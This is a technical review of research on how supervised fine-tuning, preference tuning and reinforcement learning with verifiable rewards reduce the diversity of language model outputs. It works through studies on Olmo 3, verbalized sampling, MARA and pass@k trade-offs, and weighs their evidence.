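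GX-Chen and colleagues' own experiment supports this. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number and 0 for anything else. Since both answers earn the same reward, the optimum keeps the starting model's ratio of 1s to 2s. But across several values of β, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single number. Most settled on 1, which the starting model favored, and any run that settled on 2 reversed a preference that the optimum would have kept.

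*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* suggests that training might overshoot because it maximizes average reward. A model that always outputs 1 earns as much as one that alternates between 1 and another equally rewarded output, so the reward provides no reason to keep both. Only the KL penalty resists the drift toward a single output.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to the limits of the network. With rewards of 1 for valid answers and 0 for the rest, a small β makes the ideal target close to the reference model with the invalid answers removed, which can be very varied. A real network may be unable to represent that distribution exactly, so training must favour one it can represent. Training weights validity by 1/β, while the weight on the penalty for diverging from the reference model stays fixed.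 When β is small enough, a narrow model that is slightly more reliable therefore scores higher than a varied one that sometimes gives invalid answers. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction.

Researchers also disagree about whether the direction of the KL divergence matters. KL(π ‖ π*) differs from KL(π* ‖ π), and the first, used in the derivation above, has a reputation for "mode seeking", or settling on one peak of the target and ignoring the others. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, blame the loss of diversity on this tendency, and Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose other divergences for training on checkable answers. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the reputation comes from models too simple to match the target, and that a flexible model reaches the same target with either direction. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) proves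 this for the ideal case. Both sides may be partly right, because the direction matters exactly when the model cannot match the target, and nobody knows how close a given language model comes.

Later work found that SFT also reduces diversity, whereas Kirk and colleagues had treated SFT as the varied baseline and RLHF as the cause of the loss. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) measured each step of training and found that SFT and reward-based tuning differ in how they affect the diversity of the model's token predictions and of its finished outputs. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems written by Tulu 3, an open model family built on Llama 3.1 70B. The score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, so SFT removed more than half of the base model's diversity before preference tuning began.

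Typicality bias in raters' comparisons cannot explain that first drop. It also cannot explain why Mistral's tuned model samples so much worse than its base version, if the tuning was supervised, as Mistral says. Zhang and colleagues' evidence supports the claim that preference data can sharpen a distribution that other stages of training have already narrowed, but not their broader claim that mode collapse is an inherent property of preference data.

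### Changing the reward

If the trouble lies in the target, developers can choose a different one. GX-Chen and colleagues call their remedy Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). The developer sets a threshold for a good answer. Among the good answers in a training batch, the method picks the one that the reference model finds most probable and calls it the anchor, z. Every good answer y then receives the reward

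r̄(y) = r(z) + β (ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y))

while answers below the threshold keep their original rewards. The rarer a good answer is in the reference model, the larger its bonus. In the formula for the optimum the bonus exactly cancels π_ref(y), so all good answers end up equally likely. With equally good answers at 60/40 and β = 0.1, the second gets an extra 0.1 × ln 1.5, or 0.04, and the target becomes 50/50.

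When asked to output 1 or 2, many of the MARA runs learned to produce both numbers about equally often, and they followed the format as reliably as the ordinary runs. The results on open-ended chat were less clear. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on user requests with MARA and two standard reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and RLOO. The better of the two MARA versions produced an average of 4.62 distinct kinds of answer per request, compared with 3.96 and 3.88 for the standard methods and 4.01 for the model before this training, with standard errors of about 0.25. It also scored higher with a reward model not used in training. But its semantic diversity was 0.193, no better than GRPO's and below the original model's 0.220, although its wording became more varied.

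MARA can only spread probability over answers that the reward already accepts. If a wrong answer scores above the threshold, MARA makes it as likely as the right ones, and an unusual answer that biased raters scored below the threshold gets no bonus. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a related fix that divides each reward by the outcome's current probability under the model. Rare successes then count for more, and outcomes with equal rewards should end up equally likely without a KL penalty.

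### Asking for several answers at once

Most users cannot retrain a model, but they can change the prompt. Zhang and colleagues' verbalized sampling prompt tells the model to write five responses, each with a numerical probability, and to sample them at random from the full distribution. A variant asks only for responses with a probability below 0.10. The reasoning is that a collapsed model gives its most typical reply to any request, so the prompt should request something that typically contains variety. A typical list of five jokes about coffee, for example, contains five different jokes, so requesting the list should produce more variety than requesting a single joke.

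Across poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling raised diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of direct prompting. After DPO, the Tulu model kept a diversity score of around 30% with verbalized sampling, compared with 10.8% without it. Much of the variety was therefore still in the model, but direct prompting did not bring it out. Larger models gained more, with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improving by 1.5 to 2 times as much as their smaller versions. The basic verbalized sampling prompt lowered writing quality somewhat, most of all in the smaller models, and generating five answers takes longer and costs more than generating one.

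It is less clear that the probabilities help. In Zhang and colleagues' human study, raters scored the difference between pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer per request | List of answers | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a plain list produced nearly all of the gain, while for poems and stories most of it came from asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) independently tested the original verbalized sampling prompt on simple questions with many valid answers, and found that it did worse than a plain request for all the answers. Within 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possibilities with the plain request and 78% with verbalized sampling. For Llama 8B, the figures were 92% and 89%. Jang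 and colleagues' random-choice experiments also suggest that a plain list can be enough, since GPT-4o did equally well whether it listed 20 answers or stated their probabilities.

A model that checks its own answer could use a list of answers with stated probabilities to find alternatives that repeated sampling would miss. But the probabilities are a poor guide to which alternative is right. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 for a distribution over the 50 US states, its probabilities closely matched how often each state's name appears in a large collection of training text. This suggests that asking for a distribution helps recover the base model's variety, but also that a popular mistake would receive a high probability.

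## Where one model family loses its diversity: Olmo 3 followed stage by stage

The stage-by-stage figures for Tulu 3 covered only poems. Karouzos and colleagues used 15 tasks to trace where Olmo 3 loses variety. Olmo 3's developers published its training data and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from the end of each training stage.

### Three lines from one base model

The study covers the base model and 12 checkpoints trained from it, all with 7 billion parameters. The three Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. The developers trained them with SFT on about 2.3 million examples of written reasoning from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and then with DPO and reinforcement learning. The three Instruct models went through the same kinds of training but answer directly, and their SFT examples came from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.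 The six RL-Zero models had only reinforcement learning, with rewards for mathematics, code, instruction following or general tasks. None of the reinforcement learning used a KL penalty.

The tasks range from school mathematics and programming to news summaries, short stories and questions about contested values. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6, usually with 500 prompts per task. They removed the Think models' written reasoning before comparing answers, so the scores cover only the final answers.

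### Counting different answers

The main measure compares the answers' sentence embeddings. If e_i is the vector for answer i, the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the answers are, from 1 for the same meaning to about 0 for unrelated texts. The diversity of K answers is their average distance over all pairs:

D = 1 − [2 / (K(K − 1))] Σ cos(e_i, e_j), summed over all pairs i < j

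Suppose a model gives four answers, three identical and one unrelated. Of the six pairs, the three that include the unrelated answer have a distance of 1 and the other three have a distance of 0, so D is 0.5.

An average distance is hard to translate into a number of answers. In a large sample split evenly between two unrelated answers, D is about 0.5. With four answers it is 0.75 and with eight it is 0.875, so each doubling adds less. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, propose a measure that doubles each time. They took the idea from ecology, where the exponential of the entropy over species gives the effective number of species in a population. Texts don't come sorted into species, so the Vendi score starts from a table of the similarities between every pair of answers. Dividing the table by the number of answers gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ_i add up to 1 and can stand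 in for the species' shares:

VS = exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i)

The four answers in the example have eigenvalues of 3/4, 1/4, 0 and 0, and a score of 1.75. Four identical answers would score 1, and four unrelated ones would score 4.

Vendi scores between whole numbers are ambiguous. A sample with 90 copies of one answer and 10 copies of an unrelated one scores 1.38, and so does a pair of answers with a similarity of 0.8. A score of 1.4 could therefore mean that a model occasionally gives a quite different answer or that its answers are always nearly the same. Karouzos and colleagues calculate the Vendi score from the same embeddings as the average distance, so agreement between the two measures is not independent confirmation.

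### The losses at each stage

The table shows how much of the base model's average distance each stage removed or restored, averaged over the 15 tasks:

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7% | 93% |

The effective number of answers fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the final Think and Instruct models. The loss varied by task. The final Think model kept 62% of the base model's diversity on geometry problems but only 22% on PRISM, a set of questions about contested values.

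The answers lost diversity in meaning more than in wording. On story prompts, Think's average distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while a measure of varied word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Embeddings can miss disagreement, since texts that take opposite sides on the same subject may have similar vectors. Like Kirk and colleagues, the researchers therefore measured how far answers imply or contradict each other. The score is 0 if the answers imply each other, 1 if they are neutral, and above 1 if contradictions outweigh implications. On PRISM, the final Think model scored 1.04 and Instruct 0.95, compared with 1.09 for the base model. Some of Think's similar-looking answers may therefore still conflict, although the researchers could not tell whether this reflects different viewpoints or incoherence.

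A different kind of measurement also shows the largest drop in diversity at SFT, in OLMo-2, the model whose random choices got worse at every stage. *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) measures how well a separate base model can predict the last of ten responses to a prompt from the other nine. If the responses are alike, the last one is easy to predict and the diversity score is low. A correction keeps random text from scoring high. On 150 general requests, the average score was 0.481 for OLMo-2's base model, 0.329 after SFT, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after RLVR. The DPO drop is the least certain on these prompts, because the paper describes it as significant in the text but lists a p-value of 1.0 in a table. On 39 prompts from another set, the DPO drop was clearly significant.

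RL-Zero's 93% does not prove that reinforcement learning preserves variety, because most of the RL-Zero models improved little, and training that barely changes a model's behavior will usually preserve its variety. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, their first answers were right 50% to 61% of the time, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A judge model preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time.

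### Two teachers or many

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between Think and Instruct to their training data. Think learned to imitate two teachers that answered in similar ways, so its range of answers was already narrow and DPO had little variety left to remove. Instruct learned from more sources, kept more variety through SFT and then lost much of it at DPO.

Think's low starting point explains only part of the difference at DPO, which removed about a tenth of Think's remaining diversity but more than a third of Instruct's. However, answers to the same question always have some similarity, so Think may already have been close to the lowest score it could reach. The DPO data also differed, with the Instruct set adding multi-turn conversations and preference pairs judged by GPT models.

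A larger problem with the comparison at SFT is that Instruct's fine-tuning started from Think's SFT checkpoint, not from the base model. Instruct's 38% loss is therefore the net result of two rounds of fine-tuning. The first cut diversity to 38% of the base level, and the second raised it to 62%.

This recovery shows that more supervised fine-tuning can restore variety, as it did when Skobelev and colleagues trained models on many people's answers. New errors cannot account for all of the added variety. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 92% to 73% in the second round, but the average distance among correct answers rose from 0.060 to 0.098.

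The second round drew on more sources, but it also removed the written reasoning and added examples of function calling, in which a model writes commands for other software. Any of these changes could have restored the variety. To isolate the effect of the teachers, researchers would have to train the same base model on the same prompts, with answers from two teachers in one run and from many in another. Karouzos and colleagues leave that experiment to future work, so their evidence shows only an association between data sources and the timing of the loss. But they conclude in their abstract that the composition of the data determines the collapse.

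Even if the association holds, it concerns when diversity is lost more than how much remains, since the two lines ended at 38% and 34%. Instruct still lost diversity in the later stages despite its broader SFT data.

### Answering without the written reasoning

Think also differs from Instruct in that it writes a long chain of reasoning before answering, and this reasoning might itself make the answers similar. To test this, the researchers made the Think models skip their reasoning by starting each response with an empty reasoning section. If the reasoning made the answers similar, they should have become more varied without it.

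Removing the reasoning did not make the final Think model's answers to mathematics problems more diverse. On GSM8K, the average distance between answers was 0.051 with reasoning and 0.052 without it, while accuracy dropped from 93% to 75%. On algebra problems, the distance also barely changed, and accuracy fell from 77% to 49%. Answers to PRISM's questions stayed about as similar as before, and answers on HumanEval, a programming test, became more alike.

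Turning off Think's reasoning made its summaries more varied but also worse, so it is not a good remedy for lost diversity. The increase in variety contradicts Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that variety did not recover on any task. In their own results, the distance between Think's summaries of Reddit posts doubled from 0.161 to 0.323 without reasoning, close to the base model's 0.353. A judge model chose these summaries over the reference summaries in 12.5% of comparisons, down from 38.2% with reasoning. Diversity also rose on both news-summary tasks, again with a loss of quality, and slightly on stories.

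The models had also been trained to reason before answering, so this test put them in an unfamiliar situation. The researchers removed the reasoning before measuring diversity, so they did not compare the chains of reasoning. If Think gave the same answer 16 times, the study cannot show whether it took 16 different routes or repeated one. This matters for self-critique because a model that reasons before answering may do much of its checking in that reasoning.

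### Lost variety or lost errors

A model that makes fewer mistakes will tend to give more similar answers, because there are usually more ways to be wrong than right. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* takes this objection seriously, and others have raised it too. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) starts from the hypothesis that post-training removes only low-quality information from a model's answers. It also raises the possibility that longer answers contain several viewpoints at once. If a model listed the same four views in every answer, a comparison between samples would show little diversity, even though each reader would see all four views.

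To separate lost errors from a real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks with checkable answers. They calculated the average distance among all 16 answers and then among the correct ones alone, wherever at least two were correct. If training only removed errors, the correct answers should be about as varied as before. The scores for the base model and the final Instruct model are:

| Task | All answers | Correct answers only | Share of the drop found among correct answers |
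|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable rules (IFEval) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| Algebra (MATH) | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| Geometry (MATH) | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| Programming functions (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

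The last column divides the drop among correct answers by the drop among all answers. The paper's percentages are somewhat lower for IFEval (83%) and the mathematics tasks (57% to 64%), and under 10% for HumanEval. For MBPP the paper reports 38%, but its scores imply 62% for Instruct and 65% for Think, so 38% may be the share of the drop that came from removing errors.

Both sides of the dispute are therefore partly right. Removing errors explains most of the loss on HumanEval, but on the other five tasks the correct answers also became much more alike. The HumanEval result is the least reliable, because the paper reports the base model's accuracy as 1.6% in one table and 18% in another. The split is also approximate for the other tasks. A weak model is more likely to have two correct answers on an easy question, so the base and final averages don't cover the same questions.

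Embeddings capture differences between programs only roughly, so the researchers also compared the structure of correct programs by breaking each into its nested parts and counting how many parts two programs share. On MBPP, the average structural distance fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.69 in Instruct and 0.59 in Think. On HumanEval, it fell only from 0.59 to 0.53 in Think and did not fall in Instruct. By both measures, correct programs lost much more diversity on MBPP than on HumanEval.

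By these measures, even the base model's correct mathematics answers varied little. On GSM8K, they had a Vendi score of 1.7, and the trained models' correct answers scored between 1.3 and 1.6. All solutions to a problem share its numbers and vocabulary, so these scores make it hard to tell whether a whole method disappeared.

The trade-off is easier to see in stories, which have no correct answer to filter by. The judge model chose the final Think and Instruct models' stories over the base model's in about 97% of comparisons, but the effective number of different stories in 16 samples fell from 6.9 to 2.6. This training helps a reader who wants one good story but may not help someone who asks for 16 story ideas.

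### What a vote gains

Majority voting is a practical test of whether variety in a model's answers is useful. On GSM8K, the base model's first answer was right 56.0% of the time, and a vote over 16 answers raised this to 80.4%. Voting raised the final Think model's accuracy only from 93.0% to 93.4%, but a single answer from Think was still far more accurate than the base model's vote. The base model gave at least one correct answer among 16 on 94.8% of the problems, so it could already solve most of them, and training made it do so far more reliably.

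Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's small gain from voting to the similarity of its answers, but a model that is already 93% accurate has little room to improve. A better comparison is between two models of equal accuracy. On the algebra problems, Think without its reasoning and an RL-Zero model trained on mathematics both got about 49% of first answers right. Voting added 7 points for Think and 15 for the RL-Zero model, whose correct solutions were about twice as varied.

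When answers are chosen by vote, the gain from extra samples depends on whether the model's wrong answers match each other. The paper concludes that variety among correct answers determines this gain, but that can't be the direct cause, because two correct solutions by different methods add no more votes than two identical ones. A model whose correct solutions are very similar may also tend to repeat its mistakes, which would explain the pattern. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, voting lowered accuracy.

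### Changing the training signal on purpose

Released checkpoints show what happened to one family but not what would have happened with different data. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) varied the training themselves. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each with two options that express opposing values, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six such pairs, they trained one copy of a model toward one value and another copy toward the other.

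SFT soon led all three models in the study (GPT-4.1 mini and versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4) to choose the trained side on nearly all the test questions, including those on topics left out of training. This happened whichever side the researchers had picked, even if the model had originally leaned the other way. DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1 also shifted answers toward the trained side. The researchers call this default collapse because it affects how a model answers when the prompt doesn't ask for a particular view.

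The researchers chose the direction of training and held the rest fixed, so their experiment provides causal evidence that the Olmo 3 comparison can't. One-sided training data can narrow a model under any of the three methods. But the researchers did not vary the number of teachers, so the experiment does not confirm the explanation for Think's early loss. It also used a different measure, a multiple-choice test that records only which option has the higher probability, so a 51/49 split counts the same as 99/1.

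Dierking and colleagues then told the models which value to follow. Before training, the models could follow either value, but they became steadily worse at following the one they weren't being trained toward. They also became worse at the simpler task of identifying which option matched a description of a value. On most questions where a model failed to follow the instruction, it also failed to identify the matching option, so outright refusal explained only a small share of the failures.

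This is closer to self-critique than anything in the Olmo 3 study, because a critic has to judge an answer that it would not have given. In these models, a narrower default came with a weaker grasp of the alternative, but the two are separable. The researchers took Llama 3.1 models that had almost completely lost the ability to match options to values and to follow a requested value, and trained them briefly on the matching task alone. Success at both tasks rose from near zero to over 90%, while the models largely kept their one-sided defaults. The prompts for the two tasks had similar wording, so some of the improvement may have carried over from one to the other. Even so, a model can keep giving one answer by default and still recognize another when asked about it. The experiments did not test the harder question of whether it can also recognize that its default answer is wrong, because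 both options on every question were reasonable.

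## Training on checkable problems: better first answers, fewer different ones

Olmo 3's RL-Zero models kept most of their variety, but most of them improved little. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can produce much larger improvements. In one experiment it more than doubled the share of competition problems a model solved at the first attempt, but lowered the share the model could solve in 256 attempts. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches a model anything new or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do.

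### Where the curves cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared pass@k before and after RLVR. For mathematics, they mainly used the base models Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters), and versions of them that other developers had trained by RLVR. They drew 128 samples per problem on GSM8K, MATH500 and Minerva, and 1,024 on the American competitions AMC23 and AIME24.

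The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. The researchers saw the same pattern on programming problems and problems with images, although the starting point in those comparisons was an instruction-tuned model instead of a base model.

They also ran their own training, which shows the trade-off developing. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems, and tested it on 821 others and on MATH500:

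| Training steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Most of the gain in accuracy came in the first 150 training steps, when pass@256 had hardly changed. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 on Omni-MATH by about 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4. The base model also doesn't always overtake the trained one at large k. Of the five other training algorithms that Yue and colleagues tried, one, Reinforce++, produced a model that stayed slightly above the base model at k = 256 on every set of problems.

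Accuracy and pass@k can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems with probability 0.3, so its pass@1 is 30% and its pass@16 is 99.7%. After training, it solves one problem with probability 0.95 and never solves the other, so its pass@1 rises to 47.5% but its pass@16 falls to 50%. The base model already scores higher at two samples, with 51% against 49.9%.

The result was similar on AIME24, where the Qwen2.5-7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a batch of programming problems, the trained model solved one problem that its starting model had missed and failed four that its starting model had solved.

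### Right answers by luck

With enough attempts, a model can be right by accident. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. On a four-option multiple-choice question, 16 random guesses would do so 99% of the time. Varied guesses therefore raise pass@k even if the model can't solve the problem, which could favor base models.

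Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model solved, those with accuracy below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME24, they first removed problems that a model could guess without reasoning. The base model then had a valid solution for 5 of 6 problems, excluding one unclear case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. These samples are small. Programming provides better evidence because a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck, and the curves also cross on programming problems.

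*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts a sample only if both its reasoning and its final answer are correct. The paper compares Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RLVR, using an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning. It reports that the base model often reaches right answers through flawed reasoning. This is compatible with Yue and colleagues' findings, because a model can reach most of its right answers by luck and still produce one valid solution among them. The stricter measure also depends on the judge. If one accepted solution is enough, a judge that occasionally approves bad reasoning is more likely to do so at least once as k grows.

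Pass@k at large k is therefore best read as a test of whether a right answer has more than a negligible probability. A success is more convincing when the answer is hard to guess. Failure doesn't prove that the model can't solve the problem, because a model that solves it once in 200 attempts on average still has a 28% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

### How GRPO rewards what it finds first

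Most of the trained models in the study came from group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each training problem, the model writes a group of answers, commonly 8 or 16. Each right answer earns a reward r_i of 1 and each wrong one earns 0. GRPO then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

A_i is called the advantage. Training raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative one, with a limit on the size of each update. The updated model then writes new groups of answers. If one answer in eight is right, its advantage is 2.65 and each wrong answer's advantage is −0.38. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

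The checking program evaluates only the final answer, so every successful method gets the same reward. Suppose that two of the eight answers solve a problem by algebra, one solves it with a diagram, and five are wrong. Each right answer has an advantage of 1.29, so the two algebra answers together get twice as much reinforcement as the diagram answer. Algebra is then more likely to appear in the next group, where training may reinforce it again. A valid method with a 2% chance of being used in each answer appears in only 15% of groups of eight. In the other groups, any success by another method raises that method's probability and lowers the rare one's.

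Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, analyzed this feedback in a simplified setting, where a model chooses from a fixed list of several equally good options and one bad one. Under REINFORCE, a simpler relative of GRPO, the average change in an option's score θ_i is

E[Δθ_i] = η p_i (r_i − r̄)

where η is the step size, p_i is the option's current probability and r̄ is the average reward. If two good options have probabilities of 40% and 20% and the bad one has 40%, r̄ is 0.6. The scores of the good options rise by 0.16η and 0.08η on average, so the more likely one pulls further ahead. The paper proves that without a KL penalty, both REINFORCE and GRPO eventually put all the probability on a single good option. If the options start out equal, chance decides which one. With the penalty, REINFORCE keeps the good options in their original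 proportions if it converges, in line with the KL-regularized optimum.

The proof covers one problem and unlimited training, so it does not by itself explain why a model stops solving some problems. A likely reason is that the same network answers every problem. When training strengthens a method, the model may also use it more on test problems, where no reward corrects its failures. Rare solutions get little reinforcement even on the training problems. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no success and so provide no training signal in GRPO.

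Yue and colleagues found that adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, although the theory suggests that the penalty should protect variety. They also raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. This improved pass@k slightly, but it was still lower than the base model's, so lower entropy explains only part of the gap.

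### The fall during supervised fine-tuning

The mathematics models in Yue and colleagues' study were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, so SFT cannot explain their drop in pass@k. But pass@k can also fall during SFT. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, for ten epochs on reworded school and competition problems. Pass@1 kept improving long after pass@4 and pass@32 had peaked. They also sampled 100 solutions to each GSM8K problem from Gemma at different points in training. The solutions became more alike in their final answers, their meaning and their sequence of arithmetic steps.

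As training continued, Gemma's accuracy on individual problems moved toward 0 or 1, as in the two-problem example. Dang and colleagues relate this split to pass@k with an inequality. If ρ is the model's pass@1 on a single problem, then

average pass@k ≤ 1 − [(1 − mean ρ)² + Var(ρ)]^(k/2)

A larger variance between problems lowers this ceiling. The trained model in the example has a mean of 0.475 and a variance of 0.226. At k = 2 the ceiling is 49.9%, which is the model's exact score, but at k = 16 the ceiling is 99.6% while the true score is 50%. The inequality shows why uneven accuracy lowers the score, but it can greatly understate the reduction at large k.

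Ten passes over the same data is heavy training for such small models. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for five passes on a broader collection of reasoning examples, its pass@k on AIME24 did not fall, although it rose more slowly. Later training may not reverse a fall in pass@k. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (2025), a workshop paper by the same researchers, reports that pass@k did not recover with reinforcement learning.

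Their remedy is to average the weights of an early and a late SFT checkpoint. The averaged model had a higher pass@1 than the late checkpoint and a higher pass@k than the early one, and improved more steadily in later reinforcement learning. Raising the temperature also increased pass@k, but by less, and it lowered accuracy.

The missing answers were often still among the model's most probable. In one of the small models, two ordinary samples included the right answer on about 57% of GSM8K problems, while the two most probable distinct answers included it on 76%. A critic that considered the second most probable answer could therefore correct some errors, provided it could tell which of the two was right.

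### Whether longer or broader training adds ability

In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) claim that prolonged reinforcement learning can find strategies that the base model does not reach even with extensive sampling. A related report, *Scaling Up RL* (2025), describes a training method that keeps a KL penalty but periodically resets the reference model, so the penalty doesn't keep holding the model near its starting point. The method improved the performance of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Higher scores alone cannot settle the dispute over whether RLVR finds new strategies, since both sides agree that it raises accuracy. The model had also learned from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, before this training began.

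The large gain on puzzles fits a pattern in other studies. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) trained models on several kinds of tasks and found that the outcome depends on the task and the model's size. On AIME, the curves crossed for its 7B model, but its 32B model stayed ahead of its base throughout. Even so, the paper attributes much of the improvement in mathematics to abilities the base model already had.

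*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the results. In controlled experiments, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 above the base model's only when the original training had covered the task thinly and the new problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Ordinary mathematics doesn't meet the first condition, because base models have seen so much of it.

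A more recent test on school mathematics had a similar result. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answered incorrectly with greedy decoding before reinforcement learning but correctly afterward. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples. The paper attributes most of the benefit of short training to better formatting, and finds a modest improvement in reasoning when training lasts longer.

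Learning from a stronger model can more clearly extend the range of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues found that a 7B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions scored well above its base model at every k. This kind of training removed most of the variety in Olmo 3's answers, so a model can lose variety and still gain ability.

### The overtraining account

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@k often falls but dispute what follows from it. They begin with how much pass@k gains when the probability p of solving a problem rises slightly:

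d/dp [1 − (1 − p)^k] = k(1 − p)^(k−1)

For k = 256, this rate is 256 at p = 0, about 20 at p = 1% and 0.0005 at p = 5%. Once a model solves a problem in a few percent of its attempts, further practice adds almost nothing to pass@256 but can still narrow the model's range of solutions. Chen and colleagues call such practice overtraining. They argue that one success in a group of eight attempts is enough to count a problem as solved, because at p = 1/8 the model is practically certain to succeed within 256 attempts.

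However, a single success can be luck. A problem that the model has a 0.5% chance of solving on each attempt produces a success in about 4% of groups, and its pass@256 is only 72%. Solved and unsolved problems are therefore less distinct than the argument suggests, although the researchers allow for this uncertainty in their proposed remedy.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over the MATH training set. Between the 5th and 20th passes, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it failed on a larger number that the base model had solved. Pass@256 can therefore fall even when a model learns to solve new problems, though some of those new solutions could be due to sampling luck.

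Their intervention is stronger evidence. When they trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Training only on problems with more successes tended to lower pass@256, and the drop grew with the success rate. This shows that RLVR need not reduce the number of problems a model can solve. It is weaker evidence of new ability, because every sampled answer to the failed problems was wrong, so training could only make wrong answers less likely. That leaves more probability for alternatives the base model may already have had.

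Chen and colleagues turn this into a training method that weights each problem by how much it could still add to pass@k and skips those that could add almost nothing. On OlympiadBench, the base model's pass@256 was 78.5%. It fell to 68.7% with REINFORCE but stayed at 78.5% with their method. However, their method's pass@1 was 37.1%, compared with 39.6% for GRPO. With another RLVR method, stopping training after 5 passes instead of 20 raised pass@256 from 73.7% to 77.4% but lowered pass@1 from 38.5% to 36.3%. The researchers tested only one training set and models of about 7 billion parameters.

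### Rewarding a group of attempts

Another option is to train on pass@k directly. In *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) divide a model's answers into sets of k and give a set a reward of 1 if at least one answer in it is right. A wrong answer also gets the reward if its set contains a right one, so training penalizes failed attempts less.

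They avoid the randomness of forming sets by calculating the average over all possible sets. If N answers include N_wrong wrong ones, the share of sets with at least one success is

R̄ = 1 − C(N_wrong, k) / C(N, k)

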